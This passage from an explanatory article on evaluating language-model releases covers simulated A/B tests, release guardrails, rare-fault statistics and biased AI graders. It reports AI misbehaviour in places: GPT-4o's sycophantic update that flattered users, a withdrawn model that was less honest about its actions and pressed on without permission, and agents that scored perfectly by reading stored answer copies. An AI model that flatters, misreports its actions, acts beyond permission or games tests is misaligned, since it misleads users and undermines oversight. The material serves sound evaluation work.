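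Other researchers replace the customers themselves with language models, which play users with given profiles and respond to each version of a product. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when this could reveal the effect on people. The team first takes an old experiment with real users, simulates the same users, and learns a function *m* that gives the real outcome to expect for each profile and simulated outcome. It then simulates the new experiment and calculates

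estimated effect = average of *m* under the candidate − average of *m* under the incumbent

The result is correct if two conditions hold. The first is unit-level surrogacy again: once the user's profile and simulated outcome are known, knowing which version the user saw must not help predict the real outcome. The second, which Persson and colleagues call comparability, is that simulated and real outcomes must be related in the same way in the new experiment as in the old one. The earlier example of refund instructions and a wordier style violates comparability, because a higher score meant more solved problems in one test and fewer in the other.

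Random variation in a model's responses adds another error. With one simulated response per user, the calibrated effect shrinks towards zero. Persson and colleagues suggest averaging five to ten responses in ordinary cases. On Upworthy's headline tests, raw simulated responses recovered only 39% of the effect on real readers, and flexible calibration closed the gap. Calibration on human data can correct the average effect even if the grader can't predict which individual changes will win, so this finding is consistent with Schultzberg's result from the same archive.

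A team can test the surrogacy condition on past experiments by checking whether the calibrated predictions are right on average for each version. Failing this check refutes the condition, but passing it doesn't show that the condition holds for a new kind of change. Persson and colleagues conclude that an A/B test on people is correct by design, while one on simulated users is "correct only by assumption". Those assumptions are hardest to defend for novel changes, where simulation would save the most, and a new language model is often a novel change.

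### Spotify's funnel

Spotify uses graders to filter out weak versions before an A/B test, in a process it calls an evaluation funnel. The test then shows whether the remaining versions help users and whether they make anything else worse. The company recommends running the graders on the experiment's data afterwards. If users did no better with the version that the grader scored higher, the grader measures the wrong thing. Spotify doesn't rule out that graders will eventually predict outcomes well enough to replace some experiments, and it expects to find out through this comparison.

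About 12% of Spotify's A/B tests find an improvement that the company ships. Spotify learns something useful from around 64%, such as that an idea doesn't work or that a change does damage. The 12% covers all kinds of product changes, so it doesn't measure how often graders are right. But if most changes that look good enough to test don't end as wins, a team that ships on offline results alone will often ship changes that don't help or that do harm.

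A funnel can also discard good candidates. Spotify gives the example of Qodo, a company whose offline coding tests showed no improvement from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although the model was much better at longer tasks. Filtering also distorts the record used to fit Schultzberg's rule. If only changes with good offline results reached an A/B test, the ordinary noise correction can subtract too much and make a moderate relationship look perfect. The team then has to know how the old filter worked and correct for it, or send a random sample of rejected versions to A/B tests.

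### What A/B tests cost and miss

Much of this case comes from researchers at Spotify, which has enough users to test almost anything. Smaller companies object that A/B tests take too long. Suppose 500 customers a day contact the support company, each once, and the assistant resolves 60% of their problems. An 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 9,400 customers in each group, or 38 days. Detecting a one-point difference would take about five months. In Schultzberg's illustration, the true effects on resolution have a spread of only 0.3 points, and a typical experiment measures them with a standard error of the same size. The support company would need seven months to reach that precision, and a newer model would probably have replaced the candidate by then.

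A/B tests also expose customers to a model that may be worse. Nubank limits the risk by launching each version to 1% of traffic and increasing the share if the results are good. This works well for a bank with more than 100 million customers, but 1% of the support company's traffic would be only five people a day. Starting with so few would help protect its customers from a disastrous model, but it would produce little evidence about a mediocre one.

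An experiment can also mislead if the team chooses the wrong outcome. Nubank's researchers point out that a team can usually raise satisfaction with its assistant by sending difficult or angry customers straight to human agents, so they also track the share of problems solved without an agent. A one-week window misses customers who lose trust slowly and leave months later. A/B tests also looked good for the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users. To catch such problems, Spotify monitors measures that the team isn't trying to improve, but this only works if someone has thought of the right measures beforehand.

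Tests on real users are still a better guide than offline evidence to what customers will do, but some teams can't get results from them in time. Schultzberg's rule doesn't help these teams much, because a company can learn when to skip A/B tests only by running a great many of them.

### When offline evidence has to decide

A team must rely on offline evidence if a trial can't detect the smallest difference that would change its decision while the candidate is still worth adopting. In two months, the support company could reliably detect a difference of about 1.6 points in resolution. If it expects the models to differ by less than a point, the trial won't show which is better. The trial can still protect customers, because if the two models were equally good, a trial of that size would typically rule out a loss of more than about one point. The team could then use the trial to test for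 non-inferiority, and decide whether to switch based on the corrected offline comparison and the cost of switching.

A company with 20 customers a day could detect only a difference of about eight points in the same two months, so it has to decide most replacements on offline evidence. Any company has to do the same when the outcome takes a year to appear, or when even a few bad answers would do unacceptable harm.

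Such a team should at least have its grader and its labellers judge something close to the outcome, by asking "Would this reply have solved the customer's problem under our refund policy?" rather than "Which reply is better?" It should collect its human labels on replies from the models it is comparing, and prefer a release it can reverse. After the switch, it can read what customers write next. Reading even 20 conversations a day will reveal a fault that affects one customer in ten.

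## The view that some faults should block a release whatever the average

Every method described so far lets a candidate make up for a fault with strengths elsewhere. A model that falsely promises a refund once in a hundred conversations can still win most comparisons, and may even solve more problems overall. Some people think strengths elsewhere shouldn't offset certain faults. They would list those faults before testing, set a limit for each, and reject any candidate that exceeds one, however well it does on average. A high enough penalty in the expected-loss calculation would have the same effect, but teams can rarely defend a particular figure, and the harm may fall on a few customers while everyone else benefits.

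### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, describes what went wrong.

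OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update had generally looked good, and in the A/B test, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, citing the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

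The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test also counted those ratings, so it partly relied on the same measure that had probably helped cause the fault.

By Sunday 27 April, two days of monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Before this, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned malicious users, and OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to acting on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good.

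A New York Times investigation suggests that OpenAI had a more specific warning than its account implies. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. But *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the update too eager to validate users, and that three employees described a Slack channel set up to discuss the problem. If so, OpenAI could have checked the suspicion before launch by reading a few hundred replies for flattery. Its competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

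Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late March version OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. Blocking a new model leaves the deployed one in service, so a team should check both for the fault.

### How often a veto would be wrong

This is one case, and it is well known because it went badly. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it did not say in its account how often testers had similar doubts about updates that caused no trouble, so nobody can tell from it how reliable such doubts are.

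Suppose one update in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to four of the five faulty ones and 19 of the 95 sound ones. If every objection blocked a release, 19 of the 23 blocked updates would have been sound. That could still be worthwhile if releasing a faulty update did more than about five times as much harm as losing a sound one. Usually, though, it would be better to pause the release, ask the testers what bothered them, and count how often it happens, since a mistaken objection would then delay the release by only a few days.

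Companies that run many A/B tests treat automatic warnings in much the same way. Airbnb's system flagged about 25 experiments a month for review, and the company stopped roughly five of them (InfoQ, 2021). Spotify requires teams to monitor certain guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse, in every experiment. In *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, Rydberg (2026) advises teams to define these metrics before the experiment starts and to treat a decline as a reason to investigate, leaving the decision to people.

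Rydberg attributes Spotify's 42% rollback rate to guardrails but also says it includes changes that merely failed to improve their target, so the rate overstates how often guardrails alone stop a change. Neither company's figures show how many of the stopped changes would have done well. The figures are therefore evidence that such reviews are practical, but not that they are accurate.

Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, shortly before its planned debut. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more often pressed on without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays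 latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report.

The decision shows that faults in behaviour can now stop a major release at OpenAI. It gives less support to acting on impressions, because this model had done badly on alignment tests, while the doubts about GPT-4o were not based on measurements. The company was also under unusual pressure. A week earlier, it had paused training of its most advanced models after agents exceeded their instructions. As with most vetoes, nobody will learn how the model would have behaved if released.

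Commercial pressure usually works against blocking a release. GPT-5, a safer model, replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, and some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily use by 5%. Under such pressure, a limit on a measured fault is easier to defend than a tester's sense that something is wrong.

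### Margins, and rules that combine several measures

For a measure such as the share of problems resolved, the team can require non-inferiority. The team sets a margin in advance, the largest loss it would accept, and assumes that the candidate is worse by at least that much until the data show otherwise. It calculates the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the candidate's result minus the incumbent's. The candidate passes if this lower end is above the negative of the margin.

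In the two-month trial that the support company could run, with about 15,000 customers in each group, the standard error of the difference in resolution rates would be nearly 0.6 points. If the candidate's resolution rate is 0.3 points lower than the incumbent's, the interval extends down to a loss of about 1.2 points. The candidate would then pass with a margin of 1.5 points but fail with a margin of one point, so a team that set the margin after seeing the result could decide whether the candidate passed.

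Many teams release a change unless some measure gets significantly worse. Under this rule, a harmful change is more likely to pass if the trial is small. With 200 customers in each group, the standard error is about five points, so a candidate with an observed drop of five points would pass because the drop wouldn't be significant. It would fail a non-inferiority test with any reasonable margin.

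A release usually depends on several measures. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) sets out the theory behind Spotify's decision rule. In its basic form, the rule allows a change to ship only if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail metric passes its non-inferiority test.

The success metrics need a correction for multiple testing, but the guardrails don't. With five success metrics, a useless change has five chances of a lucky win, so the team should divide its 5% significance level by five. A change that truly harms one guardrail by its full margin can ship only if that guardrail's test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other guardrails there are.

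Guardrails make it harder for good changes to pass. Suppose a change does no harm, and each of ten independent guardrail tests has an 80% chance of confirming this. The chance that all ten will is 0.8¹⁰, or less than 11%. To keep the overall chance at 80% or more, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the permitted 20% risk of missing a good change by the number of guardrails plus one. With ten guardrails, each test then needs a power of about 98%, which requires about 2.3 times as many users. The support company's two months would become four and a half, so it should keep its list of guardrails short.

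Spotify's full rule also blocks a change if any measure gets significantly worse, even by less than its margin, which can happen in a very large trial. It blocks a change too if the experiment looks faulty, for example because the two groups aren't the sizes the team planned. These two conditions can only lower the risk of releasing a harmful change, but each can stop a good one by chance, so the experiment needs still more users.

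A rule that blocks a release over certain faults cannot protect against a fault that nobody measures. If OpenAI had applied such a rule to the measures it was tracking in April 2025, the GPT-4o update would probably have passed.

### Faults too rare to appear in the test

For a false promise of a refund, the acceptable rate is close to zero, and a test may contain no examples even if the fault is real. If a model makes the mistake in a share *p* of replies, the chance that *n* independent replies are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible at the 95% level:

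upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If a test of 300 cases finds no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 1%. If the support team's 400 prompts produced no false promises, the rate could still be 0.75%, or nearly four false promises a day with 500 customers a day. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 replies with no failures, or about 4,700 with one.

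A team can estimate the rate of a fault more precisely by testing where the fault occurs. Suppose a tenth of conversations concern refunds, and the model makes false promises only in those. If it then answers 300 refund requests without a false promise, the results suggest a rate of at most 1% of refund conversations, or 0.1% of all conversations. This estimate holds only if the test requests resemble real ones, including the angry and confusing ones.

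### When the grader does the counting

People can't read every reply, so a team may want to know whether it can use a grader to establish that a failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for this that allows for the grader's mistakes. Sensitivity (*Se*) is the share of faulty replies that the grader flags, and *f* is the share of sound replies that it wrongly flags, or one minus its specificity.

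1. Choose the highest acceptable failure rate, α.
2. Have people label a sample of replies, and estimate *Se* and *f* from it.
3. Work out the share of replies that the grader would flag if the true failure rate were exactly α. This is α′ = *f* + (*Se* − *f*) × α.
4. Lower that figure to allow for chance, which gives the threshold below.
5. Run the grader on a large sample of *n* replies, and accept the model only if the share it flags is below the threshold.

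threshold = α′ − 1.645 × √[ α′(1 − α′)/*n* + α² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − α)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ ]

The value 1.645 keeps the risk of accepting a model that is at or over the limit to about 5%. The labelled sample contains *m*₁ faulty and *m*₀ sound replies. When this sample is small, the last two terms under the root are large, and the test becomes stricter.

Suppose the support company will accept misstatements of its policy in at most 5% of replies. Its agents label 500 of the candidate's replies and find 20 faulty. The grader flagged 18 of those 20 and 24 of the 480 sound replies, so its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate, *f*, is 5%. A model that misstates policy in exactly 5% of replies would have about 9.3% of its replies flagged. With 10,000 graded replies, the threshold is about 7.5% flagged, and a candidate needs a true failure rate of about 3.0% to have an even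 chance of passing.

The team could also have ignored the grader and used the 500 human labels alone. A candidate with a failure rate of 3.4% would then have an even chance of passing, so the 10,000 extra verdicts have made the test harder for a good model to pass. This is because the team has only 480 sound replies from which to estimate *f*, so it knows *f* only to within about one percentage point either way, which is a large error when the limit is 5%.

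Feng and colleagues prove when the grader does help, assuming large samples. If *R* is the model's true failure rate, the condition is

(*Se* − *f*)² > [ α² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*R* + (1 − α)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/(1 − *R*) ] / [ *R*(1 − *R*) ]

With a limit of 5%, a true rate of 3% and the same sensitivity, the grader would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 1.7% of sound replies. With a limit of 0.1% and a true rate of 0.05%, it could wrongly flag only about one sound reply in 4,400. The second figure is rough, because the formulas use a normal approximation that Feng and colleagues warn may be inaccurate for rare failures.

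In experiments with toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe replies, the test kept wrongful acceptances at about the intended 5%. With a reliable grader, it passed good models considerably more often than a test using human labels alone. Versions of prediction-powered inference usually did better still, especially when the grader was poor. However, the new test shows which of the grader's errors is causing the trouble. It is a reasonable choice for common faults, but the support team shouldn't use it for false refund promises.

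Individual flags are also unreliable when faults are rare. If 0.1% of a month's 15,000 conversations are faulty, 15 are bad. A grader that catches all 15 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will also flag about 150 good ones, so only 9% of its flags are correct. On the 400 test prompts, the same grader would flag at least one reply from a flawless candidate 98% of the time. Blocking a release on any flag would therefore block nearly every candidate, unless a person checks the flags first.

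### Fewer false alarms at MagicSchool

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for teachers and pupils, had this problem. Its graders check replies for faults such as mishandled safety issues, false facts and excessive praise, and analysts read the flagged replies. When a second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of grading, it couldn't confirm 94% of them. On one day, a supplier's upgrade to the model behind a grader cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11%, and the team had to spend time confirming that the products hadn't changed.

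Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe three remedies, which the company applied in different combinations to 21 graders:

- A grader judges a reply up to five times, and flags it only if every run finds the fault.
- Each grader uses whichever underlying model works best for its task.
- New wording in the instructions reserves a failing verdict for clear and serious cases.

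On 2,482 invented test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the real faults among them rose from 24 to 43, or from 0.6% to 49% of all flags. To check that the graders hadn't become too lenient, the team also wrote 570 replies with severe, unmistakable faults. The new graders caught all of them, while some of the old ones had missed up to a quarter of theirs.

The improvement is so large that some of it would surely remain under a stricter test, but the exact figures probably overstate it. The team tuned its graders on the same 2,482 cases it used to report results. It also checked the old flags partly with automatic rules and the new ones entirely by hand. Each grader had only 12 to 79 severe cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 74%. Nobody measured how many moderate faults the new graders miss.

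Requiring every run to agree could well make the grader miss more real faults. If each run catches 90% of real faults and the runs err independently, all three runs catch the same fault only 73% of the time. Rohlfs and colleagues accept this because their graders feed a queue for analysts, and they say the requirement wouldn't suit a system that has to stop harmful messages as they are sent.

The support team should also be careful which of the new instructions it copies. MagicSchool told six graders, including those for excessive praise and reading level, to fail a reply only if the fault dominated the whole reply. A false promise of a refund takes one sentence, so a grader with that instruction might pass the reply. MagicSchool didn't use the instruction for any of its four most critical graders.

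### Checks that need no grader

A program can detect some faults directly, such as a card number in a reply, a broken link or an invalid format. The gate that Zeloni and colleagues built has a fixed list of such faults, including exposed personal data, forbidden phrases and missing sources. One such fault in a single test case blocks the version, regardless of the average score or the statistical comparison.

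Their simulation of the statistical comparison shows why the fixed list is needed. They simulated unchanged and better versions as well as the worsened ones described earlier. The table shows what share of versions the simple three-point rule promoted and what share the gate promoted on its stricter setting.

| True change in pass rate | Simple rule, 20 cases | Gate, 20 cases | Simple rule, 200 cases | Gate, 200 cases |
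|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points worse | 41.8% | 33.0% | 29.3% | 22.2% |
| None | 59.7% | 51.4% | 82.1% | 76.2% |
| Five points better | 76.7% | 71.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

The gate blocked more of the worsened versions than the simple rule, but it also blocked more of the unchanged or improved ones. On its default setting, it promoted 29.8% to 43.9% of the worsened versions, sometimes more than the simple rule did. If a comparison of averages misses a five-point drop this often, it is very unlikely to reveal a fault that affects one reply in a thousand.

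Graders can miss faults without any outward sign of trouble. Zeloni and colleagues had two models judge whether 1,200 answers were supported by their source documents. Given one supported and one unsupported answer, GPT-4.1-nano would score the supported one higher about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Its replies were always well formed and its explanations plausible. GPT-4o managed 78% overall but only 62% on legal contracts. (Other language models, checked against human labels, had supplied the reference answers.)

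Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a grader that gave four points out of five to a code library containing working passwords. The library also silently discarded every error, which the grader praised as defensive error handling. A human expert would worry about both faults, and a simple search can find the passwords. Wahi therefore argues that a rejection by a fixed check should always override a grader's approval.

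Wahi's evidence comes from systems in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to raise its score. In about 50 rounds, the fixed checks recorded 13 rejections. Six were for drops in the measured pass rate, and three were for new instructions that told the model to read files or run commands. The total overstates what the checks caught, because it includes a broken set of instructions that, by Wahi's account, the automatic gate had approved and only a human audit caught. Wahi gives no count of good changes that the checks rejected by mistake.

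The broken instructions had got through because of a fixed program. The grader using them returned text that the program couldn't read, so the program entered a score of three out of five each time. Those scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original grader's had been. A fixed check gives the same result every time, but that result can be wrong, so a team has to test its checks as it would test a grader.

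A team can also check the test itself. One of Wahi's contract tests accidentally included a case that no model could pass without cheating. Some agents scored 47 out of 47 because they had found stored copies of the answers. They scored 68% once they could no longer read those copies. Wahi now plants impossible cases so that a perfect score prompts an investigation.

For the support assistant, a program could search replies for "your refund has been processed" and compare each match with the payment records, but it would miss paraphrases such as "the money is on its way back to you". Forbidding the model to confirm refunds, and having the company's software add the confirmation once the payment has gone through, would be safer. The model could still make vaguer promises, so the support agents should read both models' replies to 300 refund requests, few enough to check without a grader.

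If they find no false promises from the candidate, the candidate is within the limit of 1% of refund conversations, and the decision depends again on its two-point lead and the cost of switching. If they find two, the release should wait until engineers have fixed the cause and the candidate has answered 300 new requests without a false promise. But if the incumbent makes such promises more often than the candidate, blocking the switch would not protect customers, and the team should start by fixing the model they already use.

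## Whether a grader's taste for a style cancels out in a comparison

Most candidates have no fault serious enough to block them, so the decision usually depends on how far the candidate is ahead of the deployed model. Many teams trust a grader's comparisons more than its scores. They reason that because the same grader judged both models, its mistakes affect both scores and cancel when they subtract one from the other. Critics answer that the mistakes cancel only if the grader makes them equally often for both models. If the grader favors long answers and only the candidate writes them, that preference adds to the candidate's lead.

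### Equal and unequal error

Suppose the grader passes or fails each answer. Write *p* for a model's true pass rate, *Se* for the grader's sensitivity, and *f* for the share of bad answers that it wrongly passes (one minus its specificity). Then

graded pass rate = *Se* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

If *Se* and *f* are the same for both models, subtracting the incumbent's rate from the candidate's gives

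graded difference = (*Se* − *f*) × true difference

The factor *Se* − *f* is Youden's J. It lies between 0 and 1 for any imperfect grader that does better than chance, so the graded difference is smaller than the true one but has the same sign. With a J of 0.5, a four-point improvement looks like two points, and the team needs about four times as many prompts to detect it. Apart from this shrinkage, the reasoning about cancelling errors is sound, and such a grader picks the worse model only by chance.

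Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, sets out the general case, which statisticians have studied since at least 1954:

graded difference = J × true difference + favouritism

favouritism = (gap in *Se*) × *p* + (gap in *f*) × (1 − *p*)

Here J is the grader's value for the incumbent, *p* is the candidate's true pass rate, and each gap is the candidate's figure minus the incumbent's. (Li calls favouritism the "differential component".) The grader ranks the worse model higher if it favours that model by more than J times the true difference.

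A small difference in the grader's error rates on the two models is enough to bias the comparison. For example, a grader that recognises good answers equally well from both models but is more likely to accept the candidate's bad ones will overrate the candidate relative to the deployed model.

| | True pass rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Graded pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 70% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 69.0% |
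| Candidate | 68% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 70.8% |

The candidate is two points worse but looks 1.8 points better. Its true deficit, multiplied by a J of 0.7, contributes −1.4 points. The grader's extra leniency toward the candidate's bad answers, which make up 32% of its total, adds 3.2 points. A five-point gap in specificity would have been enough to reverse the order. Close comparisons are the most vulnerable because the grader's bias can be large even when the true difference is small.

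In a head-to-head comparison, the grader treats the models alike if it is as good at recognising the candidate's wins as the incumbent's, so that sensitivity equals specificity. Calling a win rate minus 50% a lead, the same algebra gives

graded lead = J × true lead + (sensitivity − specificity) / 2

The support team's grader had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70 in the 200 labelled comparisons. If people liked the two models equally, it would give the candidate a win rate of 55%. The 95% interval would lie above 50% about half the time with 400 prompts and about 98% of the time with 1,600, so adding prompts would make the team more confident in a lead that doesn't exist. On these figures, the grader's bias towards the candidate accounts for five of the six points by which the candidate cleared 50%. The other point comes from the candidate's true two-point lead, which the grader's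 errors halved.

The team can't be sure that its grader is biased toward the candidate. The grader made 29 mistakes in the candidate's favour and 21 in the incumbent's, but a grader with no bias toward either model would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

### What graders like, and how much

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured several tastes in the same way. They started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. One model rewrote each pair so that the worse answer gained a feature such as length and the better one lost it, and another checked that the better answer was still better. To test answer order, they put the worse answer first. The table shows how often a correct verdict became wrong.

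| Grader | Length (291 pairs) | Formatting (304) | Confident tone (351) | Order (500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.6% | 7.9% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 45.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 52.8% |

These figures overstate the effect on a comparison, because some verdicts changed the other way. Across all twelve features in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 correct verdicts to wrong ones and 291 wrong ones to correct ones, which lowered its accuracy by only about two points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the counts were 1,087 and 118, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points. Better graders are clearly less affected by these features, but two points would equal the support candidate's entire corrected lead.

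In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), Zarei, Chang and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian* and four graders compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. When the researchers held every model to a word limit, the slightly longer summary won 57%.

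Graders differ in whether they favour longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (a different paper from the one by Thakur and colleagues), padded 50 answers to nearly three times their length. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the longer version more often than the shorter by 40 percentage points, and Llama 3.3 70B by 44. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter version more often, by 12 points. A team that assumes its grader favours long answers may therefore correct in the wrong direction.

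**Formatting.** Soumik also showed graders the same content as plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold text and lists. All five graders preferred markdown, GPT-4o by 10 points and the other four by 40 to 76. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown on average 57% of the time, while those four graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Thirty pairs are too few to distinguish 73% from 57%, but the graders near the top of that range clearly favored markdown more strongly than these two people did.

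A confident tone affected every grader in the table less than length did, and an agent's account of its success may have no effect. Li gave three graders a proposed code change either alone or with the agent's closing message, for 100 software issues and 21 agents. Adding the message changed how often the graders accepted failed work by −1.5 to +0.6 points, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero.

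Published estimates of how much the order of two answers affects a grader's verdict vary widely. Soumik's graders, which could declare a tie, hardly favoured either position when the two answers were identical. Zarei and colleagues made their graders pick a winner between similar summaries, and the verdict changed with the order in 24% to 53% of pairs. The graders mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that three smaller graders gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% to 76% of 1,120 pairs. By contrast, in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which compared a stronger and a weaker Gemini model, the same model won overall in all ten runs whichever answer came first. Order seems to matter most when a grader has to choose between answers of nearly equal quality, which is common when a team compares two good models.

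A grader may favor answers from its own family, meaning the series of models from the same developer. This bias is hard to measure, because a Qwen grader may prefer Qwen's answers simply because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether a family's answers did better with their own family's grader than with the other graders. Four families of open models answered 194 prompts, and each family's grader compared every pair of answers in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. Answers did 6.7 points better on average with their own family's grader, with gains of 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families. Controlling for human verdicts on a subset didn't reduce the gain. Much of it may come from familiarity, since the graders could also predict their own family's wording more easily.

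Other results are mixed:

- *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores after allowing for quality, while Llama 3 8B gave its own lower ones.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, reports modest leniency towards their own families among Claude, Gemini and GPT graders.
- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader of medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did, even without knowing who wrote it.
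- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family effect for three models after subtracting human ratings and the average view of outside graders.

The average effect is probably positive, but its size for a particular grader is unknown. If the support team's grader comes from the same model family as the candidate and the incumbent doesn't, a lift like the one Awuni and colleagues measured could account for the entire six-point lead. The easiest precaution is to choose a grader from neither model's family.

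### One grader, two versions of an agent

Most of these experiments added a feature to an answer. Li used outcomes that don't depend on a grader to test whether a grader's error rates differ between real agents.

The main data came from 35 public versions of a coding agent, each of which attempted the same 250 software issues. The projects' own tests determined whether a fix worked. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol judged the fixes without running them. Claude Opus 5.5 was a fourth grader, but an outage cut its run short. Each grader's verdict depended on which version wrote the fix, even among fixes for the same issue with the same test result. GPT-6 Sol wrongly accepted between 2% and 69% of a version's failed fixes, depending on the version.

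On the same issues, the graders accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half. Li later found the same association in eight versions built on a different coding framework. A better agent's failures apparently look more like successes, so a grader tends to overrate an upgrade. The tests may have wrongly rejected some sound fixes, but when another model reviewed a sample, it disagreed with the tests about as often for weak agents as for strong ones.

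Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions in advance and used three graders, for a total of 60 comparisons. Favouritism towards the newer version averaged 6.8 points, but imperfect graders also shrink true differences, so they overstated the newer version's gain by only 2.8 points on average. The graders' decisions differed from the tests' in 11 of the 60. In eight of these, the grader reported a significant improvement that the tests couldn't establish, and in three it missed one that they could. No grader confidently picked a version that the tests showed to be significantly worse.

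That did happen with customer-service agents, which are closer to the support assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each attempted 108 retail tasks four times, and an attempt counted as a success if the shop's database ended in the right state. Claude succeeded 71% of the time and GPT-4o 62%. Three graders put Claude ahead but exaggerated the gap, while GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with an interval from 11.8 to 24.1. Part of the cause seems to have been that, in every conversation, Claude used a tool and wrote to the customer in the same turn, which the shop's policy forbade. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations and cited this rule in almost a third of them, but it never cited the rule when it rejected GPT-4o's successes.

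Favouritism did little harm on 1,106 web-browsing attempts by four agents. Graders again accepted failures more readily from the strongest agent, which mostly helped them rank the agents correctly. So in Li's data, favouritism between versions is common and usually makes an upgrade look better than it is, but only occasionally leads graders to pick the wrong model.

It also makes it unsafe to correct the candidate's score using error rates measured on the incumbent's answers. In the earlier example, the Rogan–Gladen correction with the incumbent's rates changes the candidate's score from 70.8% to 72.6%, but the true figure is 68%. The correction undoes the shrinkage but also divides the favouritism by J, which enlarges it. In Li's coding data, correcting this way raised the average error of a comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Noise accounts for some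 of the increase, but the correction multiplied the errors of simulated graders with equal error rates by only 1.7, compared with about five in the coding data. Li recommends getting reference outcomes for both versions on a random sample of current tasks, and gives a formula for the sample size.

### Swapping the order and separating the criteria

A grader's preference for answers in a particular position is the easiest to correct. If the grader sees each pair in both orders, each model is in the favoured position equally often, so the preference cancels out. Evaluators usually count a win only when both verdicts agree and otherwise record a tie. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed with the order matched the reference only 47% to 51% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 60% to 69% for stable verdicts. Discarding the verdicts that changed therefore loses little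 information.

Swapping the order of the answers and counting reversed verdicts as ties shrinks the measured lead. If a grader's verdict reverses on 160 of 400 prompts and the candidate wins 144 of the other 240, its win rate is 60% on the consistent verdicts but 56% overall, with each tie counted as half a win. Awuni and colleagues, who found reversals on 55% of pairs, point out that the ties also hide any family preference on those pairs. Swapping doesn't remove a bias toward length or formatting, because these stay with the answer in either position.

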